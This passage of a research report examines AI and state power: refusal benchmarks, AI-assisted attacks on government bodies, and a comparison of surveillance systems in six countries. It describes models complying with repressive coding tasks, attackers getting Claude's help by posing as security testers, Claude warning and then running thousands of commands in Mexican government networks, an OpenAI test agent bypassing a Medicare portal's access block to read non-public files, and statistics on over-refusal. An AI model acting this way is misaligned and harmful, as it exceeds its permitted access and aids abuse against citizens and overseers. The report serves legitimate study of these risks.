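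The effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.3, the strictest model in the main test, had a refusal rate for power grabs 41 percentage points lower at the second setting, which would leave it at about 12%. The rates for three other models changed by no more than one point. A ranking made without reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to the products that officials use. Fewer refusals aren't necessarily worse, since longer reasoning may help a model correctly identify a request from somebody who only wants a promotion. The results don't separate those cases from ones in which the reasoning led the model to help with something harmful.

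### When the purpose is in the code

In *PowerBench*, the goal of each request is explicit. *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), by the political scientist Andrew Hall, tests what happens when the goal is less obvious. Its 138 scenarios draw on the methods of past authoritarian governments and include mass surveillance, planted disinformation and hiding an AI model's safety problems from inspectors. Some involve abuses by AI companies, such as searching user data for critics of the company. The scenarios have six levels of difficulty, from a plain request to a routine programming task within software built for repression.

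Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Spreading a request over several messages did not change the results for Claude or GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek complied with every request split up this way. Euphemistic wording raised compliance somewhat for all five models.

The differences between models almost disappeared at the hardest level, where all five complied with nearly every request even though the purpose of the surrounding code was plain. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude added logging to software that gave worse answers to suspected critics of a company. There were a few exceptions. Claude completed one task but warned that the code was troubling, and it refused to improve a program for targeting dissidents.

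This result matters most for government offices, where someone planning an abuse has good reason to describe it as something else. In the tax case, the agency head asked for one more input to a fraud model. To an AI coding assistant, this would have looked like a small change to software that did catch fraud, with far fewer clues than Hall's test code contained.

The result should be treated with some caution because AI models scored the replies, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human ratings. The judges rotated so that no model graded itself. The test also did not compare the models with human programmers. Many programmers might fix a bug in a database without asking what the database was for. A model that did the same would be no worse a safeguard than the programmers it replaced, though it would be worse than the few who would have asked.

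### Promoting a state's claims

An outside attacker can spread propaganda without getting into anyone's software. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 models would help. They collected claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, excluded those that a fact-check had found true, and asked each model to write social media content promoting the rest. The four versions of the request ranged from a bare instruction to one that cast the model as a news influencer or advocacy campaigner.

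An AI judge decided whether each response repeated the claim, made it more harmful or removed the harm. A model's *integrity score* is the share of its responses that neither repeated the claim nor made it more harmful. Scores ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The three Ministral models made the claim more harmful in over 60% of their responses, often by inventing details. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the claim in 44.5% of its responses but never made it more harmful.

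A model can also score high by avoiding politics altogether, so Quelle and colleagues repeated the test with 50 harmless facts, such as France's hosting of the 2024 Olympics. Haiku relayed only 70% of these without weakening them, because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics. It relayed 9% of the propaganda, so it still distinguished well between the two. Ministral 14B relayed 96% of the harmless facts and 91% of the propaganda, so it barely distinguished between them.

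A second control used 50 well-documented claims critical of the Chinese government. DeepSeek V4 Flash's compliance fell from 96% on the harmless facts to 18% on these claims. Kimi K3's fell from 88% to 24%, partly because its provider blocked 55 of the 200 requests before they reached the model. These two models' resistance to propaganda may therefore partly reflect censorship. GLM 5.2, also from a Chinese developer, showed almost no drop.

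Quelle and colleagues tested models only in English. They measured whether the models would write propaganda, which may not indicate how the propaganda would affect readers. As with power grabs, models that refuse such requests offer little protection if a propaganda office can choose one that complies.

### Refusals that protect a government

A refusal can also deprive citizens of help in holding officials to account. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, studied this with 216 lawful, peaceful political requests. For each activity, they changed only the place names and the word for the government.

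| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Chinese developers | 86.1% refused | 24.0% refused | 28.5% refused |
| Four from US developers | 22.9% refused | 0.0% refused | 0.3% refused |

Kimi K2.6 gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the same petition concerned Chinese cities, it steered the user towards official channels instead.

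The Chinese-developed models refused 32.6% of requests to express an opinion and 59.7% of requests to organise other people. They even refused 53.7% of requests to organise in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese censorship similarly found that the state often tolerates criticism but suppresses communication that could help people act together. Whether people expect one another to act matters here, as it does in Singh's account of coups.

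Petitions and peaceful campaigns are among the ways citizens push courts and legislatures to do their jobs, so these refusals weaken institutional defence. A safety test that only counted refusals would score them as good behaviour, and it would miss answers that avoid giving direct help without openly refusing. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the models' answers were of this kind, compared with 2% in English.

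The experiment can't show that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, since training data or general caution about sensitive topics may have contributed. US-developed models also refused more often when a request concerned China. A broader comparison tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on requests adapted from Hall's test. The gap in refusals between Chinese and US models was 18 percentage points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones, but the comparison included only eight models, so chance could easily have produced a difference that large. In a separate preliminary test, Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around.

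### People who can change the model

In these tests, the researcher uses the model as an ordinary user would, but some of the people most able to abuse a model can also change it. Hall acknowledges that if the head of an AI company could alter a model at will, no test of the public version would reveal this.

A government office that builds a service on a commercial model has a milder form of this power, because it can write the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. *PowerBench* used a neutral system prompt, and Hall used none. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) tried a simple authoritarian one on 17 models, and 15 of them then gave more authoritarian responses. *AuAu* measured attitudes, such as deference to authority and support for harsh punishment. The result shows that changing a model's behaviour can take little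 effort, but it doesn't show that the models would also have carried out more abusive orders.

A company leader can go much further by retraining the model, keeping a private version that never refuses, or giving it a secret loyalty. In the earlier example where one AI model held 15 of 20 official posts, an insider who removed its refusals would raise the order's chance of success from 30% to 59%, and the public version could keep refusing as before.

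Refusals still make misuse somewhat harder for an insider. He can't simply type his request, and unless he can alter the model himself, he needs an engineer, who might object or tell somebody. How much this protects the public depends on how many people must approve a change and whether anyone independent sees the record. An inspector would learn more by testing the version an agency uses, with its own system prompt, after every update than by testing the public version, whose score could stay the same for years while the agency's version kept changing.

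### Refusing an elected official

Hall sets out the argument, without fully accepting it, that even a reliable refusal might be undesirable if the person giving the order has won an election. A request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could be ordinary administration or part of a system of repression, and the model often lacks the context to tell which. Voters chose the government but not the company that trained the model. Pete Hegseth, the head of the US defence department, made a similar complaint in the department's dispute with Anthropic, accusing the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions.

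The argument is strongest where one model does the work of many people. An auditor who refuses to open a case delays that case, but if every tax office uses the same model, its refusal stops the whole policy. Its mistakes would also affect every office. Suppose officials send a model 100,000 requests, of which 100 are abusive. If it refuses 90% of the abusive requests and 2% of the rest, it will block 90 abuses and 1,998 lawful requests. A minister could truthfully say that about 96% of the refusals blocked lawful requests, and voters might well support a decision to switch the refusals off.

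But winning an election doesn't entitle an official to have every order obeyed. The legislators President Yoon tried to keep out of their chamber were elected too, and software that refused to seal the building would have helped them against his unlawful order. Mexico's judicial reform would be a harder case, because an elected majority pursued it openly. A model that refused to help draft it would have put a company's judgement above the legislators', however much damage the reform did to the courts.

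Hall takes a middle position. He wants models to become better at recognising what they are helping to build, and wants democratic, regulatory and contractual arrangements to determine what should happen when they do. One possibility is for a model to do the work but report its concern. In the invented example, an inspector would receive 2,088 reports, about one in 23 of them genuine, which a small team could check. The minister would then have much less reason to complain of a veto. The reports would be useless if they went to the minister himself. A few weeks' delay would be tolerable for most tax audits, but reports would come too late for an order that caused harm within minutes, so a model controlling an armed drone would need to refuse such an order.

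### Simulated institutions

Tests of a single model leave out how people in an institution can correct one another. To include this, researchers can build a small artificial institution by giving AI agents the roles of minister, inspector and judge, setting the rules they work under and recording what they do. The researchers can then change one rule and keep everything else the same, which is almost impossible in a real ministry.

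The tax case could become such an experiment. A researcher could vary whether the inspector can read the system's logs, can suspend the audits without other offices' agreement, and can be dismissed by the minister. These three variables correspond to low oversight, fragmented authority and political vulnerability, and combining them gives eight versions of the agency. Each version could be run 100 times. If the abuse succeeded in 50 runs under one version and 30 under another, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

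That would establish a difference between two groups of AI agents, but human officials might behave quite differently. The refusal tests already show several ways a simulation could mislead, including through its setting. Designers may prefer an invented country to avoid controversy, but using one would have hidden most of the behaviour that mattered in the Chinese-developed models that Liu and colleagues tested.

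The description of each role could matter just as much. If a short system prompt can make most models more authoritarian, a designer may largely determine the outcome by describing the minister as ambitious. Asking the agents about their values first wouldn't be enough to predict how they will act. Einwiller and colleagues found that models often agreed with authoritarian statements in questionnaires but expressed such views much less often in realistic writing tasks.

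*PowerBench* found that models refuse requests from other agents more often than requests from people, particularly when an individual would lose power. A simulated inspector might resist a simulated minister more than it would resist a human one, unless the designer hides that the minister is an agent. If the same model plays every role, the inspector may share the minister's blind spots, which would make the institution look weaker than one staffed by people with different training and interests.

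Simulations that use AI agents are likely to be least reliable about political vulnerability, because fear is probably the hardest thing to simulate. A human inspector who defies a minister may lose his salary, his pension or his freedom. An AI agent can write what a frightened inspector might write, but it doesn't face those losses. Simulations should do better on low oversight and fragmented authority, which depend more on who can see the records and whose consent the rules require. Even there, some results will follow from the rules alone. For example, an inspector who can't see the logs will miss whatever appears only in them, whether the inspector is a person or an AI agent.

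Comparing a simulation with real events would help show whether it is accurate, but famous cases make poor tests. A model may have read about the vote in Seoul during training and could reproduce the outcome without simulating its causes. Obscure disputes between agencies would be better, especially those whose records became public after the model's training ended.

Applying simulation results to real institutions is much less of a problem where governments plan to give the work to AI agents anyway, as the United Arab Emirates has announced for half of its federal operations. A simulation could then use the same models, instructions and permissions as the real system, and could show, for example, whether an agent checking payments ever rejects one that another agent has approved. The people who give the agents orders would still be the least predictable part of the system, so real officials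 would need to fill those roles in the simulation.

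## Recorded AI-assisted attacks on public bodies

Attackers have already used AI to break into government computers, and these cases give some evidence on whether such attacks succeed mainly where defences are weak. The targets that attackers failed to enter are better evidence than a list of victims, which shows little because investigators can find some weakness in almost any organisation after a break-in.

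### An attacker who avoided hard targets

For about five weeks in early 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Firewalls are devices that control what enters an organisation's network. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, discovered the campaign when it found the attacker's tools online during routine research. AWS reports that the attacker moved on to easier targets when they met stronger defences. It concludes that AI gave the attacker speed and scale but not greater technical skill. It recommends ordinary defences, such as installing updates promptly and protecting passwords.

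Cybersecurity Dive reported that the attacker stole password databases from several victims and tried to reach their backup systems, possibly to prepare for a ransom demand. The victims had little in common except their brand of firewall. The case is good evidence of how an opportunist chooses targets, but the attacker wasn't looking for public bodies in particular.

If attacks become much cheaper, opportunistic attackers may no longer limit themselves to weakly defended targets. Suppose a successful break-in is worth $10,000, and an attempt works 10% of the time against a weakly defended body and 0.1% of the time against a strong one. An attempt is then worth an average of $1,000 against the weak body and $10 against the strong one. If each attempt costs $500, only the weak body is worth attacking. If AI cuts the cost to $5, both are. The attacker would still start with weak bodies, but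 might then attack strong ones too.

### Targets chosen for their value

Spies usually need particular information, so they can't simply attack whichever ministry is easiest to enter. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them, including government agencies.

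People picked the targets and approved the main steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operators got its help by posing as security firm employees testing defences, a disguise much like those in Hall's experiments. Claude's mistakes also slowed them down. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so somebody had to check its results.

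If "a handful" means five, the group breached about one in six of its 30 targets. Those five may have had the worst defences, or the group may have tried hardest where the information was most valuable. Anthropic published nothing about how well any of the targets protected themselves, so it is unclear which explanation is right. The case does show that a well-resourced attacker using AI can get into organisations chosen for their importance.

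Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the attackers were using its product. It spent ten days working out the campaign's extent, closing accounts and warning the organisations affected. If attackers ran a downloadable model on their own computers, no supplier would have a record of their activity, and the victims would have to notice the intrusion themselves.

### A disputed breach in Mexico

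Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person or a small group used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government bodies, according to the security company Gambit Security. These included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility (Claims Journal, 2026). Gambit's researchers did not identify the attackers but doubted that a foreign government was responsible. They found that Claude initially warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and carried out thousands of commands on government networks.

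The evidence of weak defences is stronger for the Mexican attacks than for GTG-1002. Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* reports that the attackers exploited at least 20 security flaws at various levels of government, and ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* cites outdated security practices as a significant factor. The agencies were spread across federal, state and city governments, so each may have seen only its own part of the two-and-a-half-month campaign. Nobody has reported which Mexican agencies, if any, the attackers failed to enter.

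The damage is disputed. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives Gambit's figures of 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the larger figure must include companies, duplicates or people who have died. According to SC Media, the tax authority and the electoral institute have dismissed the reported breach. Gambit sells security services and benefits from alarming findings, and the agencies benefit from denying any loss. An outside examination of the agencies' logs could show who is right.

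### The Medicare portal in Australia

The Australian case had no human attacker. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased agent by having it research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The agent used a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked the agent's access to some information, the agent got around the restriction and read non-public files.

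Almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show how long everyone took to respond.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
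| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Most of the delay came before the government knew about the incident. OpenAI found it only because it was searching old records after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company then waited at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first. OpenAI emailed its warning to an inbox for public tip-offs. Services Australia's security staff checked that inbox once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before they saw the warning. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*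 reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

Services Australia's own monitoring did not alert it to the breach. Kwon agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might not have discovered it without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated". The portal was ageing, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

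Before the breach, a 2024 audit had found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. A later audit, reported in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, found that the agency had processed 27% of confirmed data breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025.

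But similar weaknesses are so common that one case is weak evidence that they make break-ins more likely. In 2025, 59% of Australian government entities said that outdated technology hindered their security, according to Information Age's *AI agents are raising the stakes for Australia's legacy IT*. If break-ins struck entities at random, 59% of the victims would have this problem. The probability that six random victims would all have it is about 4%, so it would take at least six such cases, with no exceptions, to make chance an unlikely explanation.

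The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. In its email, OpenAI also reported no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords, but iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts this.

Early assurances about other websites also look premature. Marles said that the agent's contact with three more sites, including the Victorian health department's, had been "entirely normal" and involved only public information. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* reports that OpenAI later admitted its agents had found an exposed access key linked to a Victorian health reporting system and retrieved configuration information.

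### Who had to act in Australia

Responsibility for responding was split among several bodies. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, on the day it shut the portal, but the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute heard four days later. On 19 September, Gallagher's office asked whether Services Australia had contacted the institute, and its security chief replied that he could do so the following week. The portal was already offline, so the delay didn't leave it exposed, but it could have mattered a great deal if the same agent had been active on other government systems.

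OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had no legal duty to report the breach, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The federal police later told the inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Kwon opened his evidence on 6 October with an apology, and Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review by its own agencies, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to make companies report such incidents and to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, but it hasn't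 published the full review. The emails and messages became public on 23 November because Senator Fatima Payman had requested them.

Those documents also show that officials wanted to control when the public found out. Services Australia's security chief wrote on 18 September that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. Keeping quiet can be justified while staff are still fixing a flaw, but by then the portal had been offline for three days and the minister's staff were discussing whether OpenAI would go public first.

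### Overload without a break-in

An outsider can also use AI to overwhelm officials with public comments. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, rejected rules meant to move homes away from gas furnaces and water heaters. According to the Los Angeles Times, the district had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a campaigning platform that uses AI. Staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three replied that they knew nothing about the messages.

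The regulator could establish that some comments were false, but not how many. Spending five minutes on each of 20,000 comments would take one person about 42 working weeks. Contacting a random sample of 200 senders would have taken much less time and, if all of them had answered, would have let the staff estimate the false share to within about seven percentage points. But many people ignore such emails, and those who never wrote a comment may be especially likely to mistake them for spam.

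The abuse was using people's names without their consent. AI assistance doesn't by itself make a comment false, since a resident who approves a machine-written letter is entitled to send it. The timing doesn't show that the comments changed the vote, because board members may have opposed the rules for other reasons. The regulator was vulnerable because it had to consider thousands of comments and had no affordable way to check who had sent them.

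### What simulated networks leave out

The models used in Mexico and by GTG-1002 are no longer the most capable. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking full control of the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off alarms.

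Even fairly inattentive defenders could considerably reduce the model's success rate, because a long attack gives them many chances to stop it. If they had an independent 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of its 32 steps, an attack that would otherwise succeed would get through undetected only 19% of the time, and the model's success rate would fall from 30% to about 6%. With a 1% chance per step, it would fall only to about 22%.

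But defenders have to respond before the attack ends. Services Australia took nearly 36 hours to see an email that described the flaw, longer than the institute thought a human expert would need for the whole simulated attack. An attack with few steps also gives defenders fewer chances to catch it. The institute's result is best read as showing what a model can do to a network that nobody is watching, and nobody may have been watching the Medicare portal in June.

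### Comparing the cases

| Case | Weakness at the target | Institutional weakness | Who noticed | Evidence that defences mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls in over 55 countries | Gaps in basic security | Low oversight | Amazon | Strong: the attacker left better-defended networks alone |
| Mexican government bodies | At least 20 flaws and outdated practices | Low oversight, possibly fragmented authority | Gambit Security | Moderate: many flaws, but no record of failed attempts |
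| Medicare portal | Ageing system whose monitoring missed the breach | Low oversight, then fragmented authority | OpenAI | Moderate: auditors had already criticised the agency |
| Air-quality consultation | No affordable check on who had sent comments | Low oversight | The regulator's staff, in part | Moderate: a small sample exposed some false comments |
| GTG-1002 | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic | Weak: most targets had no confirmed break-in |

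The firewall case is the best evidence for the claim about weak defences, because Amazon saw the attacker's failures as well as its successes. The Mexican and Australian cases are consistent with the claim. It applies less well to cases like GTG-1002, because an attacker who wants a particular ministry's files can't switch to an easier target. None of the five cases depended on political vulnerability, which is to be expected because the attackers were outsiders.

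In all four break-ins, a company outside the targeted organisation found the attack. This may be because targets are bad at noticing AI-assisted intruders, or because other cases are less likely to become public. An agency that catches an intruder quickly may fix the problem without disclosing it, while a security company has a reason to publish what it finds.

Gaps in the public record can also hide the effect of weak defences. Suppose AI-assisted attackers break into 100 weakly defended bodies and 20 well-defended ones. If the weak bodies discover 20% of their break-ins and the strong ones 80%, the public record will contain 20 weak victims and 16 strong ones. The two groups would look almost equally vulnerable even though attackers got into five times as many weak bodies. Official totals have a similar problem. According to the Australian National Audit Office, government entities made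 31% of the cyber incident reports that the Australian Signals Directorate received in 2022–23. They may suffer more attacks, or they may report more of them.

Records held by AI companies could reduce this bias, because they don't depend on the victim noticing. OpenAI is using its models to search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents it missed, and says it has warned more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no similar cases involving the country's government websites. But these companies decide what to search for and what to publish, and a report of a foiled attack can advertise a company's vigilance and its model's abilities. Anthropic named none of GTG-1002's victims, so outsiders can't easily check its account. OpenAI's admission about Medicare is more credible in one respect, because it exposed the company to blame.

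### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same tools, and sometimes they find flaws before attackers do. In October 2026 researchers used an OpenAI model to find critical flaws in a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Australia took several government sites offline and patched them urgently. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate considers advanced AI potentially very useful for defence, but also says AI has let attackers operate at greater scale than ever.

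Finding a flaw helps only if it is fixed before attackers exploit it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers once took about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about ten hours. Services Australia shut the portal about 135 hours after receiving OpenAI's email. It had rated the incident as low impact and might have moved faster in an emergency, but the email alone went unread for more than 30 hours. Software that sorted the inbox might have shortened that delay, though a better model for finding flaws would not have. Cutting government cyber-defence staff makes such delays longer.

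Australian officials have mostly recommended basic improvements. An official advisory told agencies that they didn't need the most advanced AI models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also warns that a badly governed AI system can give attackers a new way in, for example if it has more access than it needs. Basic improvements suit the firewall case, where stronger defences were enough to send the attacker elsewhere, but they are less reassuring for a ministry that a foreign state has singled out.

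Attackers have the clearest advantage against old systems. A manufacturer can issue a fix for everyone when AI finds a flaw in software it still supports. If nobody supports the software, the discovery helps attackers immediately, and the agency may have to isolate or replace the whole system. Cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States, Britain and Australia, call such systems "strategic liabilities", according to Cyber Daily. Replacing them takes someone with the responsibility and the budget, and in many governments it isn't clear who that is.

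## Government AI systems with weak oversight: a six-country comparison

Unlike outside attackers, officials don't have to break into government AI systems to misuse them, because they already run them. The usual safeguard is someone independent who can inspect a system and order a halt. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez compared six government AI systems, each from a different country.

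### How the study compares the systems

The researchers chose systems that used AI for surveillance, predictive policing or the control of information, and that had enough public material about them in English. They also wanted a mix of political regimes.

| System | Country | Purpose | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety licence-plate readers | United States | Record passing vehicles in a searchable database | A private company and its customers, including police, businesses and residents' associations |
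| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects among passers-by | 13 local police forces |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Flag welfare applications for possible fraud | Amsterdam's welfare department |
| Lavender | Israel | Mark people in Gaza as suspected militants | Unit 8200 of the Israeli military |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | China | Monitor people in Xinjiang and flag supposed threats | Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau |
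| Sfera | Russia | Recognise faces in the Moscow metro | Moscow authorities with private partners |

Sania, Ziosi and Barez traced each system through ten stages: the original idea, the public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. At each stage they looked for anything that helped a government do one of six things scholars associate with authoritarian rule.

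*Coercive capacity* is the executive's control over force, threats and harassment. *Accountability erosion* is the removal or weakening of oversight. *Symbolic safeguards* are checks that make a system look legitimate but that nobody meaningfully enforces. *Information control* means manipulating what people know and invasively monitoring what they do. *Anticipatory repression* means acting against people before they have done anything, and *boundary control* means excluding particular groups, often minorities, from rights that others have. A democratic government can do any of these, so the study looks at practices instead of just sorting countries into democracies and autocracies.

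### Systems under executive control

The study calls a system centralised if executive authorities control it closely and it draws on many sources of data. IJOP and Sfera are the most centralised of the six. The study's account of them relies heavily on human rights groups and journalists because neither government has published much about oversight of its system.

IJOP combines biometric, medical, location and communications data on Xinjiang's Uyghur minority with ordinary records such as second-hand car sales. Officials can also enter religious activities, such as donating to a mosque. The cameras use advanced image recognition, but according to Sania, Ziosi and Barez, the platform uses simple rules to select people for detention. The police bureau that developed the platform also uses it, and the study identifies no outside body that could suspend it. Investigators abroad have worked out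 a good deal about its software, more than anyone has published about Flock's, which helps outsiders describe the abuse but gives them no power to stop it.

Moscow's authorities presented Sfera as a modern way to pay metro fares. According to a report by the Russian rights group OVD-Info, cited in the study, police had used it by 2022 to identify and detain 141 residents over protests. Many past protesters also reported arrests shortly before major holidays, when no protest had yet taken place. A 2022 Russian law regulates the handling of biometric data, but it exempts intelligence, national security and police work. In Peterson's model, an inherited system is misused after a change of ruler, but officials misused Sfera without one.

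Analysts checked Lavender's targets, but accounts of those checks conflict. The Israeli military says that analysts verify whether each target meets the criteria in international law and its own directives. The study relies on an investigation in +972 Magazine, which reported that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and confirmed only that he was male, because they were under pressure to meet performance standards. No independent body has published a review that could settle the matter.

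If the magazine is right that analysts checked only a target's sex, they would have missed most of Lavender's errors. The study gives its error rate as 10%. Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people, of whom 100 were not militants, and five of those 100 were women. Analysts checking only sex would correct five mistakes and approve the other 95. Such a safeguard is symbolic because an analyst's approval would still appear beside every remaining name. According to the study, Lavender may no longer be in use, partly because of international pressure, but nobody has confirmed this.

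These three systems escaped formal review in much the same way. In each case, a security or executive authority wanted the system and controlled the information about it. Any review therefore had to come from inside the same chain of command, or from a body that had no authority over national security. Few other offices had a veto, so a worried analyst or a detained passenger had nobody to appeal to.

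### Thousands of owners and one network

Flock Safety's national car-tracking network, which no government ordered, is the study's example of the opposite arrangement. Thousands of police departments, businesses and residents' associations each leased a few cameras and chose whether to share what they recorded. The network now has more than 120,000 cameras, which record about 20 billion plate scans a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). The article, a Washington Post investigation, found at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of or charged with misusing plate readers. In 26 cases, investigators said officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

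Officers needed no warrant, and the main safeguard was a log of every search, which agencies could review. An officer in Wisconsin allegedly tracked his girlfriend to see whether she had visited an abortion clinic, and according to a criminal complaint, he admitted labelling the searches "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty. EFF, a digital-rights organisation, found that many officers had entered words such as "protest" without naming a crime. 404 Media's *Cops Used Flock to Monitor No Kings Protests Around the Country* reports that EFF's records show more than 50 agencies running hundreds of searches connected with protests. A few of these investigated threats against the protesters, so a supervisor who saw only "protest" in the log couldn't tell whether a search was abusive.

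Sometimes supervisors misused the system themselves. A police chief in Georgia looked up the license plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. The woman found out how often only through a website that collects search logs released under public-records laws. A judge had refused her request for a restraining order because she couldn't prove that the abuse was continuing. The chief was facing stalking charges when he died in April 2026.

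Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, argues that such cases show the logs work, because they helped investigators catch the officers. That is true of the known cases, but many departments reviewed few of their officers' searches, so nobody knows what share of misuse was discovered. Flock has 140,000 active users and was involved in 46 of the 50 known cases, or about one case for every 3,000 users. If agencies discovered only one offender in 20, the real figure would be about one in 150.

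In July 2025, Flock began offering agencies the option to require a case number for every search, and in April 2026 it began offering an automatic review of suspicious searches. Only about a third of its 7,000 police customers had used the review by August 2026, when the company announced that it would make both compulsory (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*, 2026). Sania, Ziosi and Barez examined most of their sources in July and August 2025, before the review existed, so their study's criticism that Flock couldn't detect abuse by its users is now out of date. It is still unclear whether the review works, since Flock keeps its criteria secret to stop officers from evading them. In some towns, the alert would also go to the police chief, even if he had made the searches himself.

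### Why nobody answers for the whole

Each participant in the Flock network can shift responsibility to another. Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) states that customers own and control the data. A driver in Boulder, Colorado, asked the police for Flock's pictures of his car. The police replied that searching for them would breach the department's policy and its contractual obligations. In November 2026 a judge rejected that argument and ruled that a city can't escape its constitutional duties by contracting them out, according to Denver7's *Boulder County judge lets lawsuit over Boulder’s Flock cameras move forward*. He has not yet decided whether the cameras themselves are lawful.

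Sharing also makes it impossible for an agency to check most searches of its own cameras. A lawsuit alleges that police in the village of Elm Grove, Wisconsin, which has six cameras, searched their data about 250 times between June and August 2026, and that outside agencies searched it about three million times. At one minute per search, reviewing the local searches would take about four hours and reviewing the outside ones about 25 working years. Police1's *When the camera becomes a tracker* points out, about similar figures from Utah, that one broad query can reach thousands of networks automatically. Most of the outside searches therefore probably had nothing to do with Elm Grove, but its police can't easily find the ones that did, and they have no authority over the officers who made them.

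Courts have so far examined the network one case at a time. In January 2026, a federal judge held that the cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, did not yet invade privacy enough to be unconstitutional. He warned that this could change as the technology expanded, and WHRO (2026) reported that the plaintiffs planned to appeal. In October, a federal judge in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a deputy's search that showed a month of a driver's movements, with more than 50 sightings across several states. The deputy's only apparent reason for the search was the car's California plate. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Alabama found the Oklahoma judge's reasoning unpersuasive a month later. The United States has no federal law on plate readers, so the same misuse may be a crime in one state and a matter for the officer's employer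 in another. Idaho's attorney general said he couldn't prosecute a sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car, because misusing a plate reader was not a separate offence there.

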